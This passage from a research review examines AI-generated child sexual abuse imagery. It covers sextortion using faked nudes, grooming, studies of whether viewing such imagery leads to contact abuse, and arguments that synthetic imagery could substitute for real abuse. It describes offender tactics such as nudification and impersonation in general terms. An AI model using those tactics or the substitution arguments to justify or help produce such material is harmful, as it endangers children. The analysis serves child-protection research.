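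Thorn's 24 makers gave reasons ranging from curiosity and dares to revenge on a bully, and Pfefferkorn's respondents added extortion as an extreme case. Most makers probably know they are breaking the law, since 78 per cent of the teenagers in Thorn's 2024 survey knew that making a deepfake nude of another minor is illegal. Pfefferkorn's respondents disagreed about whether to prosecute children for it. Pfefferkorn is sceptical and prefers counselling and education for most young offenders, but some respondents rejected the idea that these are just "kids making bad decisions". The harm to victims means that a school has to act, but it doesn't determine how severe the response should be.

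### Extortion with fake images

Sexual extortion, or "sextortion", means threatening to publish intimate images of someone unless they obey. According to *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a study of how generative AI affects investigations of image-based abuse, offenders typically began by obtaining a real intimate picture from the victim. Now they need only an ordinary photograph, which AI can turn into a fake intimate image. As far as the researchers know, the later stage, in which the offender demands payment, has not changed.

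In some NCMEC cases, a child refused to send a nude picture, and the offender made a fake one and used it to demand real ones. The IWF has had reports from girls who were terrified that a blackmailer would show faked nudes to their parents or friends. In 2024 it also found a manual of more than 200 pages on extorting children, whose author recommended nudification and claimed to have blackmailed 13-year-old girls. A teenager who follows the usual advice and never sends a nude picture can therefore still become a victim.

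Cases are hard to count. The most useful figure comes from a 2024 Thorn and NCMEC analysis of extortion for money, which Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite. Among reports detailed enough to show the offender's tactics, 11 per cent involved fabricated sexual images of the child. "Fabricated" can include editing without AI. The figure also dates from before mid-2024, and the tools have improved since, so the true share today could well be higher.

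Police and NCMEC statistics do not show how common this extortion is either. The FBI warned the public in June 2023 that more victims were reporting fakes made from their social media pictures, but it gave no number. NCMEC's breakdown of its AI-related reports for 2025 has no category for extortion. Some of the reports that NCMEC could not classify may involve extortion, but there is no way to tell how many. In 2025, 397 British children told the IWF that a picture of them was fake, but they had not necessarily received threats.

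Thorn's 2025 survey includes children who never reported anything, but its question did not separate AI images from others. Thorn asked 1,003 children aged 9 to 17 whether anyone had threatened to show a sexual image of them, "real or fake", to make them do something. Four per cent, or about 40 children, said yes, as did 6 per cent of teenagers. Those who had been threatened most often mentioned demands for more sexual pictures (36 per cent), while 16 per cent mentioned demands for money. The 11 per cent figure comes only from cases about money, so applying it to all extortion would be a guess.

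Thorn's figure for all minors was 6 per cent in 2023, when it asked a slightly different question. There has been no rise so far, though one would be expected if fake images had exposed a large new group of children to blackmail. This is weak evidence, since the samples are small and Thorn has found higher rates in other surveys, but it suggests that AI has so far changed some offenders' methods more than it has increased the total number of victims.

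AI lets extortionists threaten children who gave them nothing, without first winning anyone's trust. This addition is real, even if modest. Extortionists managed without AI, and many still do. Some could simply claim to have a picture, but a convincing image that the child can see is much harder to ignore. The child can say the image is fake, but a blackmailer needs the fear to last only for an evening, and a frightened 13-year-old is unlikely to trust that parents and classmates will believe the denial.

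If there was no conversation before the threat, police also have less to trace. *Traces of Abuse* cites earlier research in which most extortion victims had been in contact with the offender on at least two platforms. Some remedies for real images also cover generated ones. NCMEC's Take It Down service, for example, accepts anonymous requests to remove explicit images of a child from participating platforms.

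### Grooming

Grooming is the process by which an adult wins a child's trust and wears down the child's resistance to abuse. In 1990 the US Supreme Court upheld an Ohio ban on possessing child sexual abuse images, partly because evidence suggested that offenders used them to seduce other children. In 1996 Congress extended this reasoning to computer-generated images, arguing that a child who cannot tell a generated picture from a photograph will react to both in the same way. A child who sees other children apparently taking part willingly may conclude that the abuse is normal.

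It is psychologically plausible that showing a child sexual abuse images could help an offender persuade the child into sexual conduct. The practice is well enough known that the US federal sentencing guidelines prescribe a longer sentence for sending CSAM to a minor for that purpose. It is much less clear how often this happens. Langevin and Curnoe (2004), in *The Use of Pornography During the Commission of Sexual Offenses*, examined 561 sex offenders, most of whom had offended against children. Seventeen per cent had used pornography at the time of their offences, and 55 per cent of those had shown it to their victims, which is roughly one in eleven of all the offenders. The study covered pornography in general, not only abuse images. Langevin and Curnoe concluded that pornography played a minor role in sexual offences overall, but they were concerned that its use mainly involved child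 victims.

The evidence for synthetic images is thinner still. According to *Briefly*, a policy summary from Global Child Exploitation Policy, offenders can use them to normalise exploitation and make a child more vulnerable, but the summary does not measure how often this happens. In the best-known case, a federal grand jury in Wisconsin indicted Steven Anderegg in May 2024. Prosecutors allege that he used an image generator to make thousands of sexual images of children and sent some of them to a 15-year-old boy. This fits the pattern that Congress feared. But an indictment is an accusation, and the charge that covers the messages, transferring obscene material to a child under 16, does not require proof that the sender meant to groom anyone.

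Offenders already have other material they can use for grooming, which is the strongest reason to doubt that AI matters much here. Adult pornography is free, legal for adults to own and can serve the same purpose, and the offenders Langevin and Curnoe studied used what was available two decades ago. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2002 when it rejected grooming as a reason to ban images that involve no real child, because many innocent things can also be used to lure children. An offender who wants pictures of children in particular can still find real CSAM, though at some risk of arrest.

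Generative tools could increase the supply of abuse material and make impersonation easier. An offender who has no access to abuse material, or is afraid to look for it, can make it. NCMEC warns that people can use the tools to create fake accounts for approaching children, and the IWF warns that synthetic pictures and voices may help an adult pose as another child. Impersonation is probably the bigger concern, because the pictures for a false identity need not be sexual, so a CSAM filter would not block them. So far, these warnings describe what offenders can do, without figures for how many children have been affected.

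## Does viewing the imagery lead to abuse?

The normalisation argument is that viewing abuse imagery can change people's behaviour in ways that endanger children, even if viewers never use the imagery itself against a child. It matters most for wholly synthetic images. Child protection bodies tend to treat the argument as settled. CARE's *Online AI generated child sexual abuse material increased in 2025* (2026), a news item from a British Christian charity, quotes the IWF's claim that AI-generated imagery "fuels sexual interest in children". Researchers who study offenders are more cautious, and most of their evidence comes from men whom police caught with recordings of real abuse.

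### The chain from viewing to abuse

The argument is that viewing the imagery can lead to abuse in steps. A person sees sexual imagery of children, usually many times. The imagery feeds fantasies about children, and as the person gets used to it, the inhibitions that stop most people from abusing a child weaken. The person then looks for stronger material or for contact with a child, and eventually abuses one. Viewers can stop at any step, so the argument does not require most of them to become abusers. It requires only that some become abusers who would not have done so without the imagery.

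Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe two groups who might enter the chain through synthetic imagery. Some heavy users of adult pornography build up a tolerance and look for more extreme or taboo material. Other people have a long-standing sexual interest in children but hold back out of moral conviction or fear of the law. To them, synthetic imagery may seem safe, victimless and perhaps legal. In a British survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 40 per cent of adults thought it was legal or were not sure.

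Most studies start with people known to have viewed CSAM and count how many have abused a child or later do so. Researchers know much less about how viewing might lead to abuse. Many offenders hold beliefs that play down the harm, for example, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues concede that evidence of a direct link between such beliefs and offending is "scant". Researchers cannot run an experiment that shows abuse imagery to one group and not to another, so every study has to rely on people who chose to view it.

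### Contact offences before arrest

*Contact sexual offending by men with online sexual offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) pooled earlier studies of online offenders, chiefly men caught with CSAM. In 21 samples totalling 4,464 offenders, about 12 per cent had an official record of a contact offence. In the six studies that asked offenders directly, 55 per cent of 523 admitted to one.

Much of that gap must be abuse that never reached the police. But 523 is a small sample, and Seto and colleagues accepted that some confessions may have been false. Results from single studies vary far more widely, from 1 to 85 per cent, according to *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online* (Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues, 2022).

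Even an exact figure would not establish whether viewing CSAM leads to child abuse. If a man has done both, his record may not show which he did first, and Insoll and colleagues cite earlier research in which some men began to use CSAM only after they had abused a child.

One figure in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021) is easy to misread. The commission, which writes sentencing guidelines for federal judges, examined the files of 1,340 people sentenced in fiscal year 2019 for possessing, receiving or distributing CSAM. It reported that 43.9 per cent of the possession offenders had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during the offence.

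Aggravating conduct includes contact offences, but also soliciting a child online, sending pornography to a child and having an earlier conviction for possessing CSAM. The share of offenders with aggravating conduct is therefore not the share who had abused a child. The commission counted attempts, even when the "child" was an undercover police officer, and conduct that never led to a conviction. Of all 1,340 offenders, 48.0 per cent had some aggravating conduct. According to the files, 29.3 per cent had committed or attempted a contact offence against a minor, and 11.1 per cent had a conviction for one, close to the 12 per cent that Seto and colleagues found in official records.

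Possession offenders also include many people who did more than view the imagery. More than a third of possession offenders had first faced a more serious charge, which prosecutors later dropped, and 56.8 per cent had distributed CSAM.

### Offences after arrest

Studies that follow offenders over time come closer to answering this question, because the viewing comes before the outcome. *The consumption of Internet child pornography and violent and sex offending* (Endrass, Urbaniok and colleagues, 2009) followed 231 Swiss men whom police had traced in 2002 through the customer records of an American company that sold illegal pornography online. Two of the men already had convictions for sexually abusing a child. Over the next six years, none of the 231 was convicted of a contact offence, but two were investigated or charged, one of whom had an earlier conviction. Endrass and colleagues concluded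 that viewing alone is not a risk factor for contact offences, at least for people who have never committed one.

That conclusion goes further than the data. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether these men offended more or less often than similar men who viewed nothing illegal. It also included only 231 men. Finding no convictions in a sample that small is compatible with a true conviction rate of up to about 1.3 per cent over six years, which may be well above the rate for men in general.

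Baskurt, Babchishin and colleagues (2025) have since assembled 30 samples with 25,978 people in *A meta-analysis of recidivism rates among individuals who commit child sexual exploitation material offending*. They could separate offenders whose only known sexual offences involved CSAM from those who had also committed a contact offence.

| Group | Followed for | New contact offence | New CSAM offence |
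|---|---|---|---|
| Endrass and colleagues | 6 years | 2 of 231 | 9 of 231 |
| Seto and colleagues | 1.5 to 6 years | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Baskurt and colleagues, everyone | about 5 years | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| Baskurt and colleagues, CSAM offences only | about 5 years | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| Baskurt and colleagues, CSAM and contact offences | about 5 years | 8.8% | 8.8% |

All of these figures come from official records. The American figures are similar. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reported that, of 1,093 offenders who left prison or began probation in 2015, police rearrested 47 (4.3 per cent) for any sex offence within three years.

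The 0.6 per cent figure is the strongest single number against the normalisation argument, but it is limited by how the groups are defined. If viewing had led someone to abuse a child before arrest, and police found out, that person would be in the group with contact offences. The CSAM-only group therefore contains only people whose viewing had not led to abuse known to police by the time of arrest, whether or not it would have done so later. Arrest may also change what people do next, and *Variables Influencing the Case Prioritisation of Men Convicted of Internet Child Abuse Material Offences* describes the effect of detection on later offending as unknown.

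Official records also miss many offences. In the studies that asked offenders directly, 38.3 per cent reported a new CSAM offence, about nine times the official rate. The gap may be smaller for contact offences. Baskurt and colleagues found only two studies that asked about new contact offences, both of men who had entered treatment voluntarily in Germany. After about two and a half years, 3.8 per cent of the men in one study reported a new contact offence, and none did in the other. Men who seek treatment are probably more motivated than most to avoid offending, so these results are only mildly reassuring.

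### How arrests distort the picture

Police have more CSAM cases than they can investigate, and Baskurt and colleagues suggest that officers may prioritise the people who look most dangerous. If so, abusers would be overrepresented among those arrested. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people view CSAM and that 500 of them, or 5 per cent, also abuse a child. If police catch 20 per cent of the abusers, perhaps because a victim comes forward, but only 2 per cent of the other viewers, they arrest 100 abusers and 190 others. Abusers then make up 34 per cent of those arrested, nearly seven times their share of all viewers.

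Now suppose that police get better at choosing their cases and catch 40 per cent of the abusers. They arrest 200 abusers and the same 190 others, so the abusers' share of arrests rises to 51 per cent, although nobody's behaviour has changed. A similar change may explain part of the rise in the share of American federal offenders with aggravating conduct, from 35.1 per cent in fiscal year 2010 to 48.0 per cent in fiscal year 2019. The rise could mean that viewers were becoming more dangerous, but it could equally mean that investigators were choosing more dangerous people to pursue.

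The way police found the Swiss men may also explain why so few had a record of abuse. Investigators worked from a list of customers, so a man's other conduct had little to do with whether they found him. Only about 1 per cent had a past conviction for a contact offence, against 24 per cent in an earlier sample that Endrass and colleagues cite from research by Seto and Eke. Endrass and colleagues could not explain the difference. But men who paid by credit card and often held good jobs are not typical of all viewers, so the Swiss sample may instead understate how many viewers have a record of abuse.

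### Surveys of people outside the courts

To reach viewers whom police have not caught, the Finnish organisation Protect Children has offered an anonymous questionnaire since 2021 to people who search for CSAM on the dark web. Insoll and colleagues analysed 1,546 responses from that year. Forty-two per cent of respondents said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing CSAM, and 10 per cent did so weekly or nearly every time. Fifty-eight per cent had at some point feared that viewing might lead to sexual acts with a child or an adult. Another analysis by Protect Children found that 37 per cent had sought contact.

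These answers are alarming but hard to interpret. "Direct contact" could mean anything from a single message to a plan to meet. The questionnaire did not ask about motives or, to avoid scaring people off, about age. About two-thirds of respondents had first seen CSAM before they were 18, and a third had been searching for it for no more than a month, so some of them may have been teenagers writing to other teenagers. More than 108,000 people opened the questionnaire, but only 9,282 started it. Those who finished may have been unusually worried about themselves or wanted to shock. Insoll and colleagues think the true figure could be higher than 42 per cent, because people fear discovery.

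Comparisons among the respondents are more useful because they bear on whether viewing leads to abuse. Of those who viewed CSAM occasionally, 23 per cent had sought contact with children, against 61 per cent of those who viewed it daily. Frequency remained the best predictor after Insoll and colleagues adjusted for the other answers. People who were in touch with other users also sought contact with children more often. The length of time someone had been viewing mattered much less. After adjustment, only those who had viewed for five years or more differed from newcomers, and only slightly. If imagery wore down inhibitions over months and years, we would expect a steadier rise. Daily viewing may also be as much a sign of strong sexual interest in children as a cause of it.

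Later work with the same questionnaire compared people who had been charged with a sexual offence with people who had not. The University of Eastern Finland's *Use of child sexual abuse material is often associated with other forms of violence* describes a study of 2,384 respondents in which those who had been charged more often had contact with children or tried to lure them. Many had continued to look for CSAM after being charged, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found low rates of reoffending. *Using survey data from offenders on the Dark Web* (Lahtinen, Honkalampi and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,782 respondents and separates those who report being charged with offences against children from those who report being charged with offences against adults.

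Other users say that viewing has little or no such effect. Endrass and colleagues cite an internet survey of men who described themselves as attracted to boys, in which 84.5 per cent said that CSAM rarely or never increased their desire for sexual acts with minors. These men had an obvious reason to say this. Self-reports are the only source of information about undetected viewers, but the answers probably depend as much on who agrees to take part as on what viewing does.

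### Users of synthetic imagery

Nearly all of this research concerns recordings of real abuse. The largest set of answers about synthetic imagery comes from a newer version of the Finnish questionnaire, funded by the British regulator Ofcom. In Protect Children's *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* (2026), 35 per cent of more than 20,000 respondents said they had viewed or created AI-generated CSAM.

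In a presentation of the *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report*, Soloveva reports that 77 per cent of viewers of AI imagery had viewed wholly synthetic images, 64 per cent had viewed images altered from pictures of real children, and 64 per cent had viewed modified versions of existing CSAM. So at most 36 per cent of the AI-imagery viewers in this sample looked only at invented children, the group on which much of the philosophical debate focuses. But Protect Children recruited people while they were searching for CSAM, so the questionnaire would rarely have reached anyone who had given up CSAM for synthetic imagery.

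There are other reasons to be cautious about these answers. Three in five respondents could not tell AI-generated imagery from real recordings, so many cannot know which they have viewed. Half of those who had viewed or created AI imagery said they had been involved in commissioning or producing it for profit. That would be about one in six of all respondents, which seems implausibly high. Some of them probably exaggerated or misread the question.

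Some respondents described synthetic imagery as a "gateway". One wrote that "eventually the novelty wears off and you need to see the real thing", and another thought that AI encouraged unhealthier fantasies, making people more likely to act on them. These first-hand accounts fit the chain closely, but a few remarks cannot show how common escalation is, or whether the writers would have moved on to recordings of real abuse anyway. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also cite a 2024 IWF observation that some forum users talked of showing AI images to non-offenders as a deliberate gateway to real CSAM. This is evidence of what those users hoped for, but nobody has counted how often it worked.

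Without direct data, Ó Ciardha and colleagues rely on theory. In Seto's motivation-facilitation model, a person needs a motive to offend, such as sexual interest in children or a very high sex drive. Whether the person acts on it depends on facilitators that weaken self-control, such as alcohol, and on the situation, such as unsupervised access to a child. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that synthetic imagery can be both a facilitator and part of the situation. It may make abuse seem normal, and people can create it in private with little effort.

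They also point out that users can tailor synthetic imagery to their own fantasies, which is the best reason to expect it to affect viewers more strongly than recordings do. However, someone who makes images alone at home may have less contact with online communities, which Ó Ciardha and colleagues expect to reinforce offending. Insoll and colleagues found that contact with other users was associated with seeking out children.

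The review presents no new data, and much of its support comes from studies of recorded abuse, including the 2021 Finnish survey. Nobody appears to have followed people who use only synthetic imagery to see what they do later.

### Three explanations for the link

Almost all researchers assume that people who view CSAM are more likely than others to have abused a child, although the studies above rarely include people who do not view it. The link could exist because viewing causes abuse, because people who abuse children also seek out images of abuse, or because another trait leads people to do both.

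If viewing causes abuse, people who view more should offend more than otherwise similar people who view less. The Finnish results on frequency fit this prediction, but those on length of use fit it poorly. The most relevant study is by Kingston and colleagues, as summarised by Endrass and colleagues. It found that men already convicted of contact offences were more likely to reoffend if they had used illegal pornography, whatever their assessed level of risk. This could be because the imagery makes dangerous men more dangerous, or because using it reveals a stronger interest in children than the risk assessment picked up.

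If abusers also view the imagery, the abuse will often come first, and the viewing will follow from an interest the person has already acted on. Research on when men began using CSAM confirms that some start in this order. This matters to investigators whatever the cause, because a CSAM arrest can lead them to a child who is being abused.

The evidence is most consistent for a shared trait, sexual interest in children. According to a chapter published by the SMART Office, which handles sex offender policy at the US Justice Department, the link between CSAM offending and paedophilia is strong enough that the American diagnostic manual treats CSAM use as relevant evidence for a diagnosis. Researchers at the University of Eastern Finland name sexual interest in children as the common factor behind these offences, along with high sex drive, thrill-seeking and trouble regulating emotions. Protect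 Children's *What Drives Online Child Sexual Abuse Offending?* describes sexual interest in children as a common motive but not the only one.

A shared sexual interest in children cannot be the whole explanation, though, because most known CSAM offenders have no recorded contact offence. Other differences seem to matter. Baskurt and colleagues report that men with only CSAM offences tend to have fewer antisocial traits and beliefs that excuse abuse, and less sexual interest in children, than men who have committed both kinds of offence. Babchishin, Hanson and VanZuylen (2014), in *Online Child Pornography Offenders are Different*, pooled 30 samples and found that contact offenders were more likely to have access to children.

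These explanations have different implications for policy. If viewing causes abuse, removing images prevents some abuse. If people who already abuse children also view the imagery, removing it may do little for children already at risk, but arrests over images will still uncover abusers. If a shared trait leads to both viewing and abuse, treating that trait and limiting these people's access to children will do more than removing images or making arrests. All three explanations could be true of different people.

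### People already at high risk

The view that fits the most evidence is that viewing matters mainly for people already at high risk of abusing a child. The U.S. Sentencing Commission came close to this view in its 2012 report. It concluded that most research suggested viewing CSAM did not cause people to commit other sex offences in the absence of other risk factors, chiefly deviant sexual beliefs and antisocial tendencies. It did not think viewing protected children either, and it warned that CSAM offences may promote existing tendencies. A German article, *Legal revision of "child pornography" (§184b German Criminal Code)*, similarly concludes that studies have not demonstrated a direct effect on abuse, but that viewing cannot be ruled out as a catalyst.

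On this view, police and probation services should give priority to people with past contact offences, antisocial histories or regular access to children. Public Safety Canada's *Internet Sexual Offenders*, a summary of the 2011 meta-analysis, similarly concludes that many online offenders are at very low risk of committing a contact offence, so intensive services for them may not be the best use of limited resources.

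A separate worry is that synthetic imagery brings in new viewers, which existing research can neither confirm nor rule out. Suppose, as another invented example, that such imagery raised the share of low-risk viewers who commit a contact offence within five years from 0.6 to 0.7 per cent. By the usual rule of thumb, researchers would need about 100,000 people in each of two groups to detect the difference reliably. Baskurt and colleagues had fewer than 19,000 people in total for their main estimate of new contact offences. Yet among a million viewers, a rise of that size would mean 1,000 more people abusing a child. A protective effect of the same size would be just as hard to detect, so the low reoffending rates do not support the substitution argument.

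## The argument that synthetic imagery replaces real abuse

Supporters of the substitution argument make two separate claims. The market claim is that if synthetic images sell as well as recordings of real abuse, producers have no financial reason to abuse children on camera. The outlet claim is that a viewer who can use synthetic images may never abuse a child. Either claim could be true without the other. Ending the trade in recordings would not help a child whose abuser never films anything, and a man whom synthetic images keep from abusing children might still pay for recordings of other people's crimes. Evidence for the market claim would have to show fewer new recordings, while evidence for the outlet claim would have to show that viewers abuse fewer children than they otherwise would.

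### The market version

The best-known market version of this argument comes from the US Supreme Court's 2002 ruling on computer-generated imagery, reproduced by FindLaw. The majority supposed that recordings of real abuse would be "driven from the market by the indistinguishable substitutes". The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a producer of recordings needs access to a child and risks a long prison sentence, whereas generated pictures cost next to nothing. The substitutes were hypothetical in 2002, but many viewers now cannot tell the two kinds apart, so the argument has a better factual basis than it did then.

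The replacement argument applies only to people who produce abuse material for money. Much CSAM is swapped or given away. Lievesley, Harper and colleagues (2023) mention profit as one motive among several in their review of research on fictional sexual material, *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*. Some users are collectors who enjoy sorting and cataloguing, and some have abused children and use the imagery to relive the abuse. Cheaper synthetic pictures will not stop a man who photographs a child he is already abusing.

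A commercial trade does exist. The Swiss men whom Endrass and colleagues followed had paid a company by credit card, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite reports of people selling synthetic images ready-made or to order. Some buyers of synthetic images might otherwise have paid for recordings, and the market version of the argument could well be right about them.

How far synthetic imagery could replace real abuse depends on what viewers want. In interviews for *The Lived Experiences of Men Who Engage in Online Child Sexual Exploitation*, men described growing used to legal pornography and then looking for newer and more extreme content. Substitution is more likely if viewers want novelty, since a generative model can keep producing new pictures. But viewers who want a record of something that happened may value recordings they can trust even more once fakes are common. Nobody seems to have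 measured how many viewers care whether the abuse is real.

The hotline figures show no displacement so far. Excluding AI videos, the IWF's count of criminal videos rose by roughly 40 per cent between 2024 and 2025. This is weak evidence against displacement, because some of the rise came from extra reviewing and because old recordings circulate for decades. If the market version of the argument is right, there should be fewer new recordings, and testing this would require counting recordings by the year of the abuse.

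Synthetic imagery might increase demand for recordings of real abuse. In August 2026, a federal appeals court deciding the case against Steven Anderegg followed the 2002 ruling. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), two of the three judges added that the market for AI images may affect demand for real CSAM, because models can be trained on it. The prosecution had not raised the point, and the judges thought the record contained too little evidence to settle it.

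### The outlet version

Moen and Sterri (2018) make the fullest case that synthetic imagery could serve as an outlet, in *Pedophilia and Computer-Generated Child Pornography*. They argue that people do not choose to be attracted to children and cannot will the attraction away, and that sexual contact with a child is wrong because it exposes the child to a high risk of serious harm. If material that involves no child can satisfy the attraction, they argue, using it may be the best course open to such a person, and governments should experiment with legal access. They consider requiring users to register with a psychiatrist, but worry that many would stay away.

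Some members of the public also hold this idea. Sheepshanks, a researcher who rejects it, reported in The Critic in 2024 encountering versions of it thousands of times after a BBC interview, and named it the "substitute hypothesis".

Moen and Sterri accept that rehearsing an act in fantasy may lower a person's resistance to doing it. They counter with an internet survey by David Riegel, in which 84 per cent of respondents called child erotica a useful substitute for sexual contact with boys. Endrass and colleagues appear to cite the same survey for a nearly identical figure but a different answer, so one of the summaries may have attached the number to the wrong question. Moen and Sterri concede that people may misremember or misjudge their own behaviour, and that it is hard to know what they would have done without the material.

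Moen and Sterri also quote James Cantor, a psychologist who works with sex offenders, as saying that "men commit their offenses when they feel the most desperate". Cantor concluded that blocking harmless outlets makes such men more desperate. His long clinical experience deserves some weight, but desperation has many causes. Moen and Sterri cite research that people offend when they are lonely, and synthetic imagery does little to relieve loneliness.

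There is also testimony on the other side. *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders*, an analysis of press reports, describes an offender whose collection of more than 30,000 images and 600 videos was entirely computer-generated or cartoon. He said he was worried about its effect on him and could see himself going on to worse offences, including against children. This is one man's account, and he may have wanted to seem remorseful, but he is the kind of user the outlet version of the argument is about.

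Ó Ciardha and colleagues object to the comparison with harm reduction for drug users. A clinic that supplies a controlled drug measures the dose and supervises the patient, whereas people use synthetic CSAM alone, in any quantity, and can make it more extreme at will. This objection applies to the imagery now in circulation, but less to the psychiatrist's register, which is supervised.

### National crime figures

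Because individual accounts are unreliable, Moen and Sterri turn to countries where pornography became easier to obtain. Their main example is a 2011 study of the Czech Republic by Milton Diamond, Eva Jozifkova and Petr Weiss. All pornography was illegal there until communist rule ended in 1989. For the next 18 years it was easy to buy, and possessing child pornography was not a crime. Diamond and colleagues found significantly fewer police reports of child sexual abuse in the second period than in the first. Reported rape did not increase, and lesser offences such as indecent exposure declined, although murder, assault and robbery all rose. This contrast is the study's main strength, because it makes a general fall in crime an unlikely explanation.

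The study cannot support this conclusion, however. Diamond and colleagues had no measure of how many people viewed abuse imagery and relied on one publisher's sales of pornographic magazines and the share of households with internet access. Reported child abuse had also been falling since the early 1970s, for reasons they could not explain, and during a long decline the average for later years will be lower than the average for earlier ones regardless of what happens in between. Reports rose again to peaks in 1995, when magazine sales passed four million, and in 1998. Diamond and colleagues attribute the rise to a government drive against child prostitution. They may be right, but if one campaign can change the figures that much, so can many other changes that followed the fall of the dictatorship.

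Earlier work on Denmark by Berl Kutchinsky and on Japan by Diamond and Ayako Uchiyama used a similar method, comparing police figures for sex crimes with the availability of pornography as it grew. In both countries, possessing child pornography was legal for a long time and reported child sexual abuse fell. Similar results from three countries are stronger evidence than results from one, but all three sets of figures cover only offences known to the police. Pornography of every kind also became available at the same time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of child pornography from that of other pornography.

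National trends also cannot show what imagery does to an individual. Suppose better child protection cuts abuse by 30 per cent while imagery raises it by 10 per cent. Abuse would still be 23 per cent lower, and anyone who looked only at the national total would conclude that the imagery had helped.

The arrival of broadband gave economists a better test, because it reached some places before others for technical reasons. Nolte (2017), in *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder*, compared municipalities in western Germany before and after the roll-out. The telephone network there was laid out in the 1960s, and households more than 4,200 metres from a distribution frame, where local lines meet, could not get broadband without costly building work. For each extra percentage point of households with access, reported child sexual abuse fell by 0.059 cases per 10,000 inhabitants, while cases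 of illegal pornography rose. Nolte took this as a sign that consumption of such material had replaced some abuse, mainly by people connected to the child's family. Diegmann (2019), in *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime Offenses*, a later version of the study, adds that changes in reporting do not explain the effect.

This is the strongest population-level evidence for the outlet version, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. Average broadband coverage rose from zero to 84 per cent of households, which by this estimate implies about five fewer cases per 10,000 people. Police recorded only about one case per 10,000 both before and after broadband. At most, the estimate applies to small differences in coverage near the cut-off, and it may be too large. An earlier draft also found that child abuse rose in neighbouring municipalities, which would mean that some of it had moved there.

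In Norway, by contrast, Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2013), in *Broadband Internet*, studied a public programme that rolled out access between 2000 and 2008 and found that internet use substantially increased reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes. According to Nolte, the Norwegian data showed no effect on child abuse. Moen and Sterri, who mention the study only in a footnote, describe it as also covering sexual abuse of children.

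John Danaher, who has written on the ethics of sex robots, called the research on child pornography and abuse "mixed". Moen and Sterri disagree and see a clear tendency towards less abuse. Danaher's reading is better, since the most careful studies have conflicting results and broadband gives people access to far more than pornography, so its effects can't be attributed to pornography alone.

### Dolls, fiction and the missing trial

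Child-like sex dolls raise a similar question to wholly synthetic images, because no child takes part. In *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls*, Harper and Lievesley (2022) used online forums to recruit and survey 85 men who owned one and 120 men who were attracted to children but owned no doll. Some questions described hypothetical abuse and asked how the respondent would react. On the items about whether they would act, owners averaged 1.42 on a scale from 1 to 7 and non-owners averaged 2.05.

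Only 38 owners and 41 non-owners answered those questions, and men who were less inclined to abuse children may have been more likely to buy a doll. The answers about past conduct do not support the outlet version of the argument. Of those who answered, 20 per cent of owners and 16 per cent of non-owners said they had had sexual contact with someone under 16 since turning 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey did not establish whether the owners' contact happened before or after they bought the doll. When asked what else they used their dolls for, 17 owners mentioned photography or art, and only one mentioned preventing offending.

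The evidence that dolls increase risk is no better. Harper and Lievesley criticise a report for the Australian Institute of Criminology, a government body, which found no empirical research on whether dolls increase or reduce abuse but concluded that they could reasonably be expected to make it more likely. The report's caution may be defensible as policy, because children would be harmed if dolls did increase abuse, but its conclusion is a judgement about risk, not an empirical finding.

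People attracted to children disagree about what helps. Lievesley and colleagues cite one study in which some reported abstaining from masturbation to manage their risk, and another in which many used fantasy to cope and to avoid CSAM. Other work links suppressing the attraction to a greater fear of offending. Both groups could be right about themselves, in which case any single policy would harm some people.

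Nobody appears to have tested synthetic imagery as an outlet in a trial. Lievesley and colleagues reported in 2023 that no empirical work had examined any kind of fictional sexual material in treatment, whether dolls, stories or drawings. They suggested adding such material to an existing programme for offenders, such as the Healthy Sex Programme in Britain, and checking whether it reduces sexual preoccupation. The law would stop such a trial in many countries. Even if preoccupation fell, a small trial could not show that fewer children were abused, because new contact offences are too rare for it to detect a difference.

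### The net effect

Suppose the outlet version is true of some people. Whether children are safer overall still depends on everyone else, and the sum is simple:

net change in abusers = (new or escalating viewers × rise in their risk) − (viewers who switch × fall in their risk)

In an example with invented numbers, 2 per cent of 10,000 people who already view recordings of real abuse would go on to abuse a child. If they switched to synthetic imagery and the share fell to 1.5 per cent, there would be 150 abusers instead of 200. But the same imagery, because it seems safe or legal, might also attract 10,000 people who would never have looked for recordings. If their risk rose from 0.5 to 1 per cent, there would be 100 abusers among them instead of 50, cancelling the reduction. The table shows how the result changes if only the number of new viewers varies.

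| New viewers | Abusers added among them | Abusers avoided among those who switch | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 50 | 40 fewer |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 | none |
| 30,000 | 150 | 50 | 100 more |

The fall in risk among the people who switch is the same in every row. A clinician could therefore truthfully report that patients had improved while the total number of abusers rose. Existing viewers could also add to that total. If 1,000 of them became used to synthetic imagery and their risk rose from 2 to 7 per cent, there would be 50 more abusers. For the market version of the argument, the calculation would also include any children spared because producers had stopped.

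The pool of possible new viewers is large. *Crossing the Line*, a 2026 study of escalating pornography use, cites research suggesting that some people view CSAM for its extremity rather than out of sexual interest in children. Most of them are presumably unlikely to abuse a child, but there are many heavy users of adult pornography, so a very small increase in risk among them could outweigh a larger benefit to a small group.

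Nobody has measured this inflow. The Finnish survey recruited people who were searching for CSAM, so it would mostly miss those who began with synthetic imagery and never looked for anything else. A useful survey would sample the general population and ask whether people saw real or synthetic imagery first, and whether one had replaced the other. Until someone does that, nobody can say whether the net effect is positive or negative.

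### Images of real children

Even if synthetic imagery did replace real abuse, an objection to altered images would remain. They use a real child's face or body, and that child has a complaint however many other children the image might protect. In *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, Benn uses the example of fake sexual images of children to reject the assumption that pornography can wrong the person shown only if making it involved sexual abuse. Benn argues that a faked picture can still be a picture of someone, and that making it without that person's consent is wrong. A child cannot give that consent. Someone who accepted this argument could agree that altered images prevent abuse and still refuse to allow them.

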